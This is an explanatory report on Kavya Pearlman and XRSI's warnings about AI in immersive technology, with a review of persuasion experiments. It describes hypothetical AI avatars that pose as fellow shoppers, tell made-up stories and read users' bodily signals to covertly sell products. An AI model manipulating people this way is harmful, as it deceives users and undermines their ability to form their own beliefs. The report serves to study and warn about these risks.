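# Kavya Pearlman and XRSI on AI in Immersive Technology: Risks and Proposed Rules

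## Who is Kavya Pearlman, and why does she treat AI and immersive technology as one problem?

Kavya Pearlman is an information security researcher who founded XRSI, a nonprofit that writes privacy and safety standards for virtual and augmented reality. The organisation began in 2019 as the XR Safety Initiative and took the name X Reality Safety Intelligence in June 2023. XR stands for extended reality, which covers virtual reality (a fully computer-generated environment), augmented reality (digital objects laid over the user's real surroundings) and mixed reality (digital objects that also interact with those surroundings). Pearlman has argued since at least 2022 that XR and artificial intelligence should be treated as one safety problem. XR devices record how people's bodies respond to what they see, and AI can use that record to influence them.

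### From Facebook and Second Life to XRSI

During the 2016 US presidential campaign, Pearlman worked at Facebook as an outside consultant on third-party security, helping to work out which checks outside parties should have to pass. She traces her interest in privacy to that job. In *XR Safety Initiative*, a 2019 episode of the Voices of VR podcast, she told host Kent Bye that she had converted to Islam and kept quiet about it because her family background is traditionally Hindu. When she started at Facebook, she opened an account and kept the default privacy settings. Within four or five days, distant relatives were threatening to kill her if she came back to India.

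She also saw what detailed user profiles made possible, and came to believe that anyone with enough of this data could sway how large numbers of people vote. Her story about the threats is first-hand evidence of what a careless default can do. Her claim about votes is far larger, and in the interview she supported it only with her own observations, which cannot establish how much profiling changed the 2016 result. The claim matters here because a concern with influence, more than with exposure, connects her Facebook work to her later warnings about AI.

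She next worked as director of information security at Linden Lab, the company behind Second Life, an online world where users appear as avatars (digital figures that represent them), build things, socialise and trade in a virtual currency. She also advised on Sansar, the company's virtual reality platform. In *How to guarantee privacy and safety in the metaverse*, a December 2023 interview with the XR developer and blogger Tony, she recalled a "revolving door of regulators" at Linden Lab and problems ranging from money laundering to sexual role play. She and her colleagues learned to sort risks by what a user was doing. Someone who builds an object can hide a malicious script in it, people who meet can harass or mislead one another, and people who trade can launder money. XRSI later used the same categories in its account of the metaverse.

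These concerns led to an organisation partly because of a meeting with Ibrahim Baggili, a security researcher at the University of New Haven. Baggili, Peter Casey and Ananya Yarramreddy had attacked the two most popular virtual reality systems of the time, the HTC Vive and the Oculus Rift. Voices of VR reported that they could switch on a headset's camera without the wearer's knowledge and alter the virtual environment so that people walked into real walls. In a study with human participants, they steered wearers to a chosen spot in the physical room without the wearers noticing, and named this the Human Joystick attack. The experiment did not involve AI, but it showed that someone who controls what an immersed person sees can also control what that person does.

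Pearlman announced XRSI in May 2019, with Baggili as a co-founder. In 2022 she said its purpose was to find risks before they caused harm and to give engineers guidance they could use while writing code, whereas other nonprofits mostly addressed policy. By then, she said, it had more than 160 advisers and volunteers. XRSI also advises companies, including VRROOM, the virtual concert business where Tony worked, so his interview is friendly.

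### What XRSI means by the metaverse

XRSI's warnings often concern "the metaverse", a term from the science fiction novel *Snow Crash* that companies have used very loosely. *The Metaverse and Standards* (Wallace and Rosenberg, 2023), a white paper that Pearlman co-wrote for Australia's national standards body, gives XRSI's definition of the metaverse as a "network of interconnected virtual worlds" with four characteristics. Presence is the feeling of being physically inside a digital place. Persistence means that objects and places continue to exist when nobody is using them, so people can own property there or keep up relationships. Immersion is the degree to which the place absorbs a participant, who may forget the physical room. Interoperability lets people move freely between worlds and platforms.

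XRSI also says the metaverse is the next version of the internet, produced by converging technologies including AI, XR, neurotechnology, sensors that read the body, and distributed ledgers such as blockchains. A later version of the definition on XRSI's definitions page adds robotics.

In 2022 Pearlman insisted that no single platform, whether Second Life, Roblox or anything from Meta, is the metaverse, because there is only one metaverse and it is still evolving. By that definition, the metaverse is largely a forecast, and the forecast looked doubtful when the white paper appeared. Wallace and Rosenberg reported that Meta's Horizon Worlds had aimed for 500,000 daily users in 2022 and had not reached 200,000. But headsets and smart glasses are on sale whether or not anyone ever connects the virtual worlds, and Pearlman's case for linking XR to AI depends mainly on what those devices measure.

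### How a measurement becomes personalised content

A headset has to measure its wearer to work. To draw a virtual room correctly, the software needs the position and direction of the wearer's head many times a second. Augmented reality software on a phone does something similar by combining the camera image with readings from the gyroscope and accelerometer. The EDPS, the European Union's data protection supervisor, says movement can be measured up to 1,000 times per second.

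Eye trackers shine infrared light at the pupils and use the reflections to work out where the wearer is looking. Microphones pick up the wearer's voice, and outward-facing cameras record the room and anyone in it. In its first privacy framework, XRSI (2020) also listed heart rate, skin response and electrical muscle activity among the signals XR technologies collect. It concluded that XR is useless without data collection, so a user can't simply decline all of it.

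Smart glasses can sense less and still feed an AI system directly. Fortune (2025) described one of the two designs that Google had planned for 2026, a light frame with cameras, microphones and speakers but no display. The wearer can ask Google's Gemini model about the surroundings, and the response affects what they hear next rather than what they see.

Software can then infer facts that the wearer never stated. Some inferences take little more than geometry. The EDPS notes, for example, that the distance between a headset and the floor gives a fair idea of the wearer's height. Others are statistical guesses, which the EDPS treats more cautiously. It attributes to "some authors" the finding that head position and movement can indicate attention deficit disorder, autism or dementia. A chart published by XRSI shows what eye trackers might reveal from measures such as pupil size, gaze fixations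 and blink rate. The possible inferences include age, gender, cultural background, drug consumption, mental health and personality traits. The chart treats all of these alike, though a system could plausibly be good at estimating sleepiness and poor at judging personality.

The last step is to act on the inference. One commercial example is Inseye Tiny, a product featured in a session at the 2026 Augmented World Expo (AWE), the main trade conference for XR. According to the organisers' description, AWE's *From Eye Movements to User Context* (2026), it reads eye movements to detect what a wearer is doing, so that AI glasses can learn when to wait, when to nudge and when to open a notification. This is a vendor's account of its intentions and includes no test results. The stated aim is benign, since wearers would benefit from fewer interruptions, but the same kind of system could also detect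 when someone is tired and easy to sell to. It could then measure the wearer's response and start the process again. Louis Rosenberg, an XRSI adviser and one of Pearlman's co-authors, calls the hostile version of this cycle the AI Manipulation Problem.

AI therefore both interprets the sensor signals and selects or generates the content that follows. Pearlman refuses to separate the technologies because privacy rules limited to data collection don't cover the use of that data to steer someone, and chatbot rules limited to words don't cover the stream of bodily reactions. In The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast's *Guardians of the Metaverse*, recorded in 2022, she warned that AI might persuade people into decisions they did not really want: "They would think it's their decision". She said her concern went beyond privacy to human agency, meaning a person's ability to form beliefs and make choices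 without hidden steering.

In the same conversation, Pearlman used the phrase "human in the loop" to mean a person whose body supplies the data, as if that person were one more component of the network. Engineers normally use the phrase to mean a person who supervises an automated system.

### Two kinds of inferred data

XRSI has coined two terms for what software infers about people from their body signals and behaviour. The older term is biometrically-inferred data, which XRSI defines as datasets that result from information inferred through behavioural, physical and psychological biometric identification techniques and through "other nonverbal communication methods". The techniques include face and voice recognition, eye tracking, and analysis of how a person walks. One example would be an estimate of how sleepy a wearer is, based on how long and how often they blink.

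The term fills a gap in legal vocabulary. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, biometric data is data that allows or confirms the unique identification of a person, such as a fingerprint. An estimate of how sleepy someone is does not identify them, but an employer or an insurer might want it. American law has a similar gap. Jameson Spivack of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, pointed out in *New Infographic Highlights XR Technology Data Flows and Privacy Risks* that the biometric privacy law in Illinois applies to voiceprints and scans of the face, hand, retina or iris, but does not explicitly cover eye tracking or behaviour.

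Pearlman defined psychographically-inferred data on The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast as data that results from inferring "neurological, psychological, or behavioral patterns". XRSI intends the term for the area where XR meets neurotechnology. Pearlman's example was a profile of someone's emotional state, built by recording neurological responses to different stimuli.

The two terms overlap. XRSI's chart for biometrically-inferred data already includes mental health and personality, which are surely psychological, and both definitions mention behaviour. An engineer with a wearer's pupil size and an estimate of the wearer's mood could reasonably file the estimate under either term. The distinction seems to depend more on the kind of sensor than on what the data reveals. Pearlman wanted both terms in law, and legislators would have to distinguish them more precisely than XRSI has.

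### From data collection to AI

In 2018 Pearlman published an article called "Virtual Worlds - Real Risks" in a cybersecurity magazine. XRSI's *Virtual Worlds Real Risks and Challenges* (2022) dates her research into the "massive data collection" of virtual worlds to the same year. Data remained her main subject for the next few years. When Bye raised the prospect of AI systems mining biometric profiles in 2019, she answered by talking about decentralised alternatives to the big platforms and about holding those platforms accountable. A 2020 speaker biography from USENIX, an association for computing researchers, described XRSI's field as virtual, augmented and mixed reality and did not mention AI. In *Virtual Worlds Need REAL Governance of Privacy and Safety* (2021), Pearlman and Scharlat called for a security and privacy framework because of how much biometric data XR devices could gather.

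AI was a minor topic in this early work. XRSI's 2020 framework mentioned it alongside 5G networks and brain-computer interfaces, and gave it one sentence in the glossary. XRSI's report on a December 2021 roundtable included AI in an older definition of the metaverse, and suggested that AI processing of XR data could count as "profiling" under European law. By the autumn of 2022, Pearlman was citing the image generator Stable Diffusion, which had spread through design work within about a month, as evidence that technology was speeding up. Pearlman and XRSI were therefore already linking AI to immersive technology before their emphasis changed in 2023.

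Her complaint to Tony in December 2023 shows how far the emphasis had moved. When he asked how to balance technical progress in AI against privacy, she said she didn't know and objected to how people were framing the question. People were discussing AI everywhere, she said, but hardly anyone was discussing its effect on immersive systems, where people would meet AI through avatars and which might soon include brain-computer interfaces and robotics. She said that nobody had set "the rules of engagement between humans and AI", and that she saw many reports on AI but none focused on these emerging systems.

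"None" was an exaggeration, because the white paper she had co-written seven months earlier recommended that Australia look at responsible AI on metaverse platforms. Her broader point, that immersive technology got little attention in the AI debate of 2023, is easier to accept, although she offered no count of reports or policies to support it.

Pearlman objected to companies alone deciding what the limits should be, but she did not want less AI in these devices. In the same interview she proposed that glasses should use AI to recognise a bedroom or a bathroom and stop recording, much as an owner can mark off rooms for a robot vacuum cleaner. She had been mugged in Milan around the time Meta's first camera glasses came out, and thought a recording might have helped her with the police, who did nothing. Growing up as a woman in India had also taught her to value anything that kept her aware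 of her surroundings.

The change soon showed in XRSI's programme. In All Tech Is Human's *Responsible Tech Org Leader Interview*, Pearlman listed child safety in "AI-augmented environments" and security in an "AI-powered metaverse" as concerns for the organisation in 2024. At AWE in June 2025, XRSI launched Responsible Data Governance, a standard that covers AI, cloud, immersive and traditional systems, according to XRSI's *Helping Build Safety & Inclusion in Emerging Tech Ecosystem*. Metaverse Standards Forum's *Special SDO Session* (2026) presented it as a standard for "immersive and AI-integrated systems". An undated profile, Interledger Community's *Kavya Pearlman*, uses almost the same phrase for her own work and names her as head of both XRSI and a second organisation, Cautelare.

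Others around XRSI have extended the combined argument to new areas. *Immersive Technologies and Human Subjects Protections*, a January 2026 research article by Scott, Chaudhary and Bagade, applies it to research ethics, where immersive studies make it harder to contain what researchers learn about participants. Scott, the lead author, heads XRSI's medical council.

AWE's *Kavya Pearlman* (2026), her biography for that year's conference, still describes her field as immersive and emerging technologies. The industry at that event had moved closer to the combination of AI and immersive technology she had been describing. Meta's keynote, according to AWE's *Unlocking Presence* (2026), was about AI glasses turning from "reactive tools into proactive, context-aware companions". The 2025 standard changes the reach of her project more than its reasoning. XRSI had always argued that XR needs its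 own rules because XR data is unusually revealing. The standard also covers ordinary cloud systems and treats immersive technology as one setting among several, so XRSI has to show that it still deals with gaze and movement as closely as the earlier, narrower work did.

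## What harms do Pearlman and XRSI expect from AI in immersive worlds?

In *The Metaverse and Standards*, the May 2023 white paper for Standards Australia, Pearlman and three co-authors set out the harms they expected. Her co-authors were Louis Rosenberg; Catriona Wallace, who founded the Responsible Metaverse Alliance; and Bhanujeet Choudhary, then XRSI's chief of staff. The four start from the claim that first-person experiences in a virtual world can have as strong a psychological effect as real events. Whoever controls that world can therefore reach its users more personally than a website can.

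The paper groups the risks as human, societal, legal, informational and financial. It adds four categories that it credits to Rosenberg alone: mistreatment by other users, crime, abuse by companies, and damage to psychological wellbeing. Nearly everything it says about AI avatars (simulated people whose speech and behaviour AI produces) falls under Rosenberg's categories. Some of the other risks don't depend on AI, such as injuries to headset wearers who bump into real objects.

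XRSI returned to the subject in December 2023 at Metaverse Safety Week, its annual awareness campaign, held that year as a series of online roundtables. Its reports on the roundtables combine its own text with summaries of what guests said. In XRSI's *Navigating the cyber frontier in the AI-powered metaverse* (2023), Pearlman says that the metaverse has extended the "attack surface" (security researchers' term for everything an attacker can get at) to people's brains and to society as a whole. In her view, someone who shapes what people see can target their judgement without breaking into a computer.

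That report divides threats into old ones such as phishing and ransomware, old ones that AI makes worse, and new ones such as stolen avatars and hacked brain-computer interfaces. It lists threats as different as forged digital collectibles and attacks on people's brains without estimating how likely any of them is. XRSI also used Swarm AI, a group decision tool from Rosenberg's company, Unanimous AI, to ask participants which "threat actor" worried them most. They chose "AI acting on instructions". Their choice fits Rosenberg's own argument that the danger comes mainly from software that follows the instructions of a sponsor, a criminal or a government, rather than from software that escapes human control.

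### How the AI Manipulation Problem works

Rosenberg's AI Manipulation Problem is a feedback loop. An AI system tries to influence a particular person, senses how that person reacts, and adjusts its approach. It repeats this until it achieves the intended result or gets as close as it can.

Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, compares the loop to a thermostat. A homeowner sets a temperature, a thermometer measures the room, and the thermostat turns the heater on or off. In the manipulative version, a sponsor sets the goal, such as a purchase. Cameras, microphones and eye trackers monitor a person instead of a room, and a generative AI system changes what that person sees and hears.

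The comparison makes the structure clear, but it probably makes the process sound more dependable than it is. A persuasive avatar has to guess someone's mood and which sentence will change it, while a thermometer measures temperature directly and a heater reliably warms a room.

The white paper predicts avatars that look and talk like any other user and pursue a promotional goal while reading people's faces and voices. In an invented case based on that description, a woman is looking at backpacks in a virtual shop, and a manufacturer has paid the platform to sell her one that costs $140. An avatar that looks like another shopper stops beside her and says it took this backpack hiking last month and everything stayed dry. Her eyes stay on the backpack, but her face doesn't change and her reply is flat. The software infers that she likes the bag and doesn't care about hiking.

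The avatar switches to commuting and mentions the laptop pocket. She smiles slightly and asks about the price. When she hears it, her brow tightens and she takes longer to answer, which the software treats as resistance. The avatar says it hesitated too, until its last cheap bag split at the seam. She quickly replies, in a warmer voice, that the same thing happened to her. From then on the avatar talks only about durability, and she buys the backpack.

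The avatar has never been hiking or owned a cheap bag, so its friendly advice was false from the first sentence. The software chose each new story based on her reaction to the last one. Unless a rule prevents it, the platform can also record that stories about shoddy goods persuade her, and use that information next week through an avatar with a different face.

### Why the authors fear this more than a targeted advertisement

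Targeted advertisements also use personal data, and advertisers already learn from clicks which version works. But people can usually recognise an advertisement, which the white paper argues lets them treat it with some scepticism. The woman in the shop has no reason to be sceptical, because she mistakenly believes both that a person is talking to her and that this person has nothing to gain. The white paper describes the damage as a loss of "epistemic agency", a philosophical term for people's control over what they come to believe.

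They also argue that the software could detect more than a human seller could. Heart rate, breathing and facial expressions too brief for people to see may reveal feelings the customer never meant to show. Rosenberg adds that the customer cannot read the avatar in return, because its face and voice express no real feelings and the system can pick them for effect. The customer also cannot learn the avatar's habits, because she seems to meet a different stranger each time, even as the platform gathers information about her over many conversations.

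Rosenberg's 2026 paper extends the disguise to the avatar's appearance. An avatar could change its sex, accent, clothes or mannerisms to suit each customer, or blend a little of the customer's own face into its own to gain trust. He illustrates the idea with *Privacy Lost*, a 2023 short film in which a husband, wife and son sit at the same restaurant table in AI glasses. Each sees a different server, and each server persuades its customer to order more.

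Good salespeople already do all this. They try a line, watch the customer's face and try another. The white paper partly concedes this when it remarks that people usually call such a loop a conversation. Patient teachers work the same way, so the loop can't be wrong in itself. It becomes objectionable when it involves a hidden sponsor, a false identity, or access to signals that people cannot control.

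Those features can also occur separately. An avatar that recited a fixed script would still deceive the woman if she took it for a shopper. A clearly labeled avatar would not deceive her about what it was, but it could still use her pulse to find her weak points. Pearlman and XRSI treat the combination as one problem, though a rule against disguise would still allow the labeled avatar.

XRSI hasn't always used the term "AI Manipulation Problem" as Rosenberg does. Its cybersecurity report extends the term to tampering with an AI system to bias its results, and to deepfakes, which are AI-made images, video or sound that imitate real people. Neither requires a feedback loop. A day after that roundtable, Rosenberg opened another one on regulation, and XRSI's *An urgent need for global regulations and governance for AI and emerging technologies* (2023) reports his narrower meaning, which is conversational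 AI that adapts to a user's responses and emotions. This meaning is more useful because it identifies a specific process that a regulator could look for.

### Impersonation, cloned voices and sexual deepfakes

Criminals could use the same avatars without any elaborate sensing. The part of the white paper credited to Rosenberg describes how they could appear as a friendly stranger to win a victim's confidence, or copy the face and voice of someone the victim knows. A fraudster might pose as a colleague to get company secrets, or as a relative to get bank details. The paper cites a 2022 warning from Charlie Bell, a Microsoft executive, that companies should prepare for phishing by avatars that impersonate co-workers. By 2023, fraudsters were already using cloned voices of family members in telephone scams.

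XRSI argues that deepfakes could do more damage in virtual worlds than elsewhere online because people there depend heavily on appearances. Victims also can't treat an artificial-looking face as a warning sign, the way they could on a video call, because every face in a virtual world is artificial.

XRSI's report also warns that someone could copy or hijack a user's avatar and damage the owner's reputation. At the same roundtable, the virtual reality developer Andreea Ion Cojocaru said that some people were starting to identify more with their avatars than with their physical selves. For them, having an avatar stolen might feel more like an attack on who they are than like having a password stolen. Her remark was an observation from her field, and the report gives no figures for how common this is.

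Melodena Stephens of the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government raised a different objection to digital copies. According to XRSI's *Human Rights in the AI-powered Immersive Worlds* (2023), she foresaw companies replacing workers with AI, or using reproductions of dead people against their families' wishes. Using someone's voice, face or skills without permission would be wrong even if the copy fooled nobody.

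Pearlman's most personal example also concerns consent. When Tony asked her in December 2023 to imagine the metaverse 15 years ahead, she described waking up, putting on AR glasses and not having to worry about where her data would end up, or that someone might "create an awful avatar of Kavya Pearlman" and turn it into pornography. She did not say that this had happened to her.

She wanted to be able to trust technology companies to help in such a case, as she trusts American Express to cancel a fraudulent charge. The comparison understates the harm, because a card company can restore all the money, while a platform that deletes an abusive avatar from its servers cannot recall copies that other people have saved or make viewers forget what they saw.

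### Hidden promotion and "mis-experiences"

Advertising in an immersive world doesn't require conversation. The white paper calls sponsored objects and events in a user's surroundings "virtual product placements", and warns that people may take them for ordinary parts of the scene. Rosenberg gives the example of a sports fan who sees a passer-by wearing his team's jersey, which advertises a bar a few blocks ahead. Other people on the street may see something else, or nothing.

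Films also contain product placement, but everyone in the cinema sees the same can of cola. If each person sees their own version, a friend cannot point out the placement, and a journalist or regulator who walks down the same street may find no trace of it.

Rosenberg also describes how AI could change the setting itself. A shop could make the aisle with expensive goods look brighter to customers it believes are rich. A city could cover a homeless encampment with the image of a construction fence, so people wearing AR glasses never learn it is there. He accepts that AI that only persuades customers to spend more is no threat to society, but he worries that governments and political groups could use the same methods for propaganda. They could do this without making false statements, as in the fence example.

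The white paper calls this sort of deception "mis-experiences", by analogy with misinformation. It suggests that mis-experiences in the metaverse could manipulate people on a mass scale and calls for more research, but doesn't define the term further. A reasonable reading is that a mis-experience is a false event that people think they witnessed, rather than a false report. Someone who seemed to have stood in a crowd that booed a politician would have to doubt their own memory, not just a writer's account.

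XRSI takes the idea further with "Phantom Timeline Syndrome", in which users have trouble telling whether they remember something from a virtual world or from real life. XRSI presents this as something that might happen as virtual worlds become more convincing, not as an established diagnosis. At the human rights roundtable, the educational psychologist Marisa Zalabak made the more modest claim that too much time in virtual reality could affect people's sense of reality and their social skills. She also warned of addiction and overreliance.

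### Children who befriend AI characters

Pearlman told Tony that children would both visit and create virtual worlds, where they would meet AI chatbots and "artificial intelligence beings". She asked who should be responsible for these worlds, and wanted protections in place before children were harmed rather than compensation afterwards. She was seven months pregnant and said the subject had become more personal.

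XRSI and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, held a roundtable on these risks. XRSI's *Safeguarding the young generation in the AI-augmented worlds* (2023) warns that children who interact with avatars and influencers may develop a false sense of personal connection and trust. Companies can exploit that trust by putting advertisements in children's entertainment. If a character recommends a purchase, for example, a child might take it as advice from a friend.

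The passage on false connection doesn't specify that AI controls the avatar. Elsewhere, the report lists dependency on AI agents and manipulation by them as separate concerns. Together, these passages describe a child who befriends an AI character that is trying to sell something. This is the AI Manipulation Problem applied to children, who are less sceptical than adults.

The white paper also warns that adults could use AI avatars and voice cloning to pose as children of any age or sex and win the trust of children they intend to abuse. It blames augmented reality filters that reshape users' faces, which are already on phones, for distorted body image among teenage girls. It predicts that immersive worlds will make this much worse.

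Several of the roundtable's speakers said they lacked evidence. Catherine Knibbs, a psychotherapist who works on online harms, acknowledged that there was little robust research on child development in the digital age. Steven Vosloo of UNICEF said data on generative AI was scarce, and Jessica Stone, who spoke about AI in therapy for children, called for more research on how it affects their development. When the organisers used Swarm AI to ask how best to reduce young people's dependency on AI, the group did not settle on an answer, and XRSI recorded the result as "BRAIN FREEZE!" with 0% conviction.

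Larry Magid of ConnectSafely, an online safety organisation, worried about overprotecting teenagers. He argued that they are entitled to agency, free speech and participation, and he objected to extending American rules for young children's data to people over 18 without regard for those rights. Pearlman also builds her case on agency, so his point is hard for her to dismiss. A platform that excluded teenagers to protect them from manipulative characters would also limit their choices.

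### From virtual worlds to smart glasses

The 2023 white paper set most of its examples in virtual worlds, though it already predicted that AR glasses would record which shop windows people looked into. By 2026, Rosenberg's main example was set in a real coffeehouse. A man wearing AI-powered AR glasses is thinking of buying a car, and a sponsor has paid to reach him. The software waits until he looks away, then adds a lifelike couple chatting within earshot at the next table.

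When a slight smile or a change in his pupils shows that he has started to listen, the couple begin talking about how happy they are with their new car. They go on to its performance if he pays closer attention when they mention the engine, and they drop the sound system if his attention fades. The software gets all the information it needs from his body without him saying a word, and he may go home believing that he overheard two satisfied customers.

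Someone who enters a virtual shop at least knows it is artificial. The tables, staff and most of the customers in the coffeehouse are real, so the man has less reason to suspect the couple.

Current smart glasses cannot produce this scene. Rosenberg distinguishes them from what he calls true augmented reality, in which virtual objects fit their surroundings so well that the brain accepts them as part of the same world. He says two headsets, the Apple Vision Pro and the Meta Quest 3, meet that standard, but few people would wear either to a coffeehouse. Glasses without a display couldn't show the couple.

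But glasses without a display can still play audio. Rosenberg expects AI assistants that see and hear what their owners do and whisper advice throughout the day. Owners will know that the assistant is artificial, which removes one part of the deception, but they may not know whether somebody has paid for a recommendation. He also fears that people will stop questioning an assistant that seems cleverer than they are. This version of his argument depends much less on future hardware because it requires only a trusted voice and an undisclosed sponsor, not lifelike avatars.

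According to XRSI, Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, told the regulation roundtable that AI in the same kind of device, the company's smart glasses, could translate languages and make daily life more accessible. Such uses would also make the glasses harder to give up. If the glasses started recommending shops, a blind person who relies on them to describe a street could not easily stop wearing them.

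## How far does the evidence support these warnings?

Experiments published in 2026 leave little doubt that AI can change people's minds, and in typed conversations it now does so better than expert humans. Pearlman, Rosenberg and XRSI also claim that an AI becomes more persuasive by reading people's bodily signals, and that hidden influence is more dangerous than open influence. There is much less evidence for these two claims.

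### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was an AI or a human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. Compared with a chat about a neutral subject, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm moved opinion by 6.9 points, and AI moved it by 5.9 points more.

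In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI by about 21 pence.

The AI systems won by supplying more information. They wrote 294 words per message on average, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at a human pace, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours studying how it had beaten them. How persuasive a conversation was closely related to the number of checkable claims in it, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

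This explanation doesn't fit the white paper's virtual salesperson very well. An avatar posing as a fellow shopper has to speak in short remarks, so it can't present as many facts, which is what put AI ahead. Participants rated the slower, terser AI as more humanlike. The avatar would still be formidable, because the slowed AI matched some of the best debaters in the world and a platform could place a copy beside every customer. But Hackenburg and colleagues used no headset, avatar or body sensor, so their results can't show that reading a customer's face would help.

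The effects also faded. When the researchers recontacted participants in the opinion experiments five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, they could no longer detect any effect after about four and a half months. This fading is reassuring about lasting political change, but less so about shopping, because a seller needs the customer to agree only once.

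Rosenberg expects AI to become even more persuasive by tailoring its approach to each person. Argyle (2025) found that in political persuasion, neither customised messages nor interactive conversations with the AI persuaded people much better than a single generic message. This weakens Rosenberg's expectation but doesn't refute it, because customising a message to someone's profile is cruder than adjusting to their facial expressions from moment to moment.

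### Does hiding the persuasion make it stronger?

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert influence over a much longer period. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

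Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The white paper argues that people are most vulnerable when they don't realise someone is trying to influence them. If concealment were a large advantage, eight weeks of it should have moved opinion more.

The two groups probably heard very different amounts of argument, though. A chatbot that argues only when an economic policy comes up may rarely get the chance, whereas an openly persuasive conversation is entirely about the policy. The experiment therefore compares two realistic ways of using a chatbot but doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that ordinary persuasion experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

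An immersive system might not have to wait for an opening. The avatar in the virtual shop starts the conversation, which is already about the product for sale. In Rosenberg's coffeehouse, the man can't avoid overhearing the couple praise their new car. The study involved neither immersion nor emotion sensing. It is therefore good evidence against one kind of hidden influence, an assistant that slips in arguments when it gets the chance, but weaker evidence about the scenes that worry Rosenberg.

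Being open about persuasion may also protect people less than the white paper assumes. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, researchers warned some participants that the AI would try to persuade them. The warning did not detectably weaken the AI's effect, although the estimate does not rule out a reduction of up to about six points. But those participants were hearing facts against a false belief, and people might resist more if they knew that a backpack manufacturer was paying for the conversation.

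Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Most of the strong results concern persuasion, while Pearlman and Rosenberg mainly fear manipulation. Simon also doubts that success in experiments will easily translate into real-world influence, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that it has not. This is a fair challenge to predictions of mass manipulation, but a well-hidden campaign would leave few traces, so the lack of visible cases is weaker evidence against manipulation than it would be against open campaigning.

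### Reading the body during a conversation

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, came much closer to Rosenberg's feedback loop. Twenty-four people wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations, lasting six to eight minutes, with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the readings at every turn, along with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. In the other two, it received neither. Participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

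While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the readings and 2.33 when it didn't. Over the whole study, their opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. The average shift was 0.57 points larger with sensing on a seven-point scale, but with so few people the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about one point.

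The study's design doesn't show whether the body signals mattered. The sensing version of the chatbot had extra instructions as well as extra data, and the instructions may explain most of the difference between the versions. A control version with the same instructions and made-up readings would help separate the two effects. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the readings, with question marks in 68% of its replies rather than 92%. People may simply find a chatbot more convincing when it makes statements than when it keeps asking questions.

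An earlier pilot offers some evidence that the readings had an effect. Judges who compared the chatbot's replies saw signs of emotional adaptation in almost every case when it had readings and instructions, but in only 15% of cases when it had instructions alone. The pilot did not test whether the chatbot identified people's emotions correctly.

Once participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot as less persuasive, and the advantage of sensing shrank to 0.33 points. Their opinions showed no matching change. Disclosure always came after two conversations, so Wei and colleagues can't separate its effect from the effect of those conversations. One participant's comment supports Pearlman's worry about agency. Even after learning that the chatbot had the signals, this person "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

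### Talking to a character

Wei and colleagues left out an avatar so that reactions to a face would not affect their results. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested avatars on ordinary screens. They assigned 576 Americans to talk aloud with one of four animated characters, type to a chatbot, or have no conversation. The characters were a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actress Emma Watson and an unnamed woman. Participants then made four choices, each between two products that differed in packaging.

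People who typed to the chatbot chose the greener product no more often than people who had no conversation. Those who spoke with any of the characters chose, on average, between 0.4 and 0.6 more green products out of four. No character made people more willing to donate money or share climate information. The shopping was imaginary, and the experiment can't separate the effect of a face from that of a voice.

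The whale influenced choices about as much as the human characters did, even though nobody could have mistaken it for a fellow shopper. If that holds for commercial persuasion, an avatar doesn't need to pass as a person to sell things, and XRSI's white paper overemphasizes disguise.

In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations with an AI shifted opinions even when the researchers had given some versions of it no instructions to persuade. Rosenberg's account would not cover influence without a persuasive goal, because it begins with a sponsor who sets a target.

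Researchers have also put AI avatars inside headsets, but often to answer other questions. *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?* (2026), for instance, describes a virtual reality study in which 21 people asked an avatar or a chat window about apps' privacy policies. The study examined how well they understood the policies, not whether the avatar could persuade them. None of these experiments combined a lifelike avatar with body sensing and a hidden sponsor, so the full AI Manipulation Problem is still a prediction based on parts that researchers have tested separately.

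### False experiences and false memories

The white paper's term "mis-experience" comes from *Misinformation in Virtual Reality* (Brown, Bailenson and Hancock, 2023), which was published a month earlier and used it for a person's experience of a virtual scene that presents misinformation. The three had taught a Stanford class in which students built a moonscape. The teachers walked up to the lunar lander as avatars, heard a noise behind them, and turned to find a warehouse with film cameras and snacks for the crew. The scene depicted the conspiracy theory that Hollywood faked the moon landing.

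The example shows only what a group of students could build. The teachers didn't come to doubt the moon landing. Brown and colleagues wrote that they knew of no research that had deliberately tested misinformation in virtual reality, but they cited a few studies in which people later remembered virtual events as real. Those studies lend some support to XRSI's "Phantom Timeline Syndrome" as a description of occasional confusion, but not as a medical condition.

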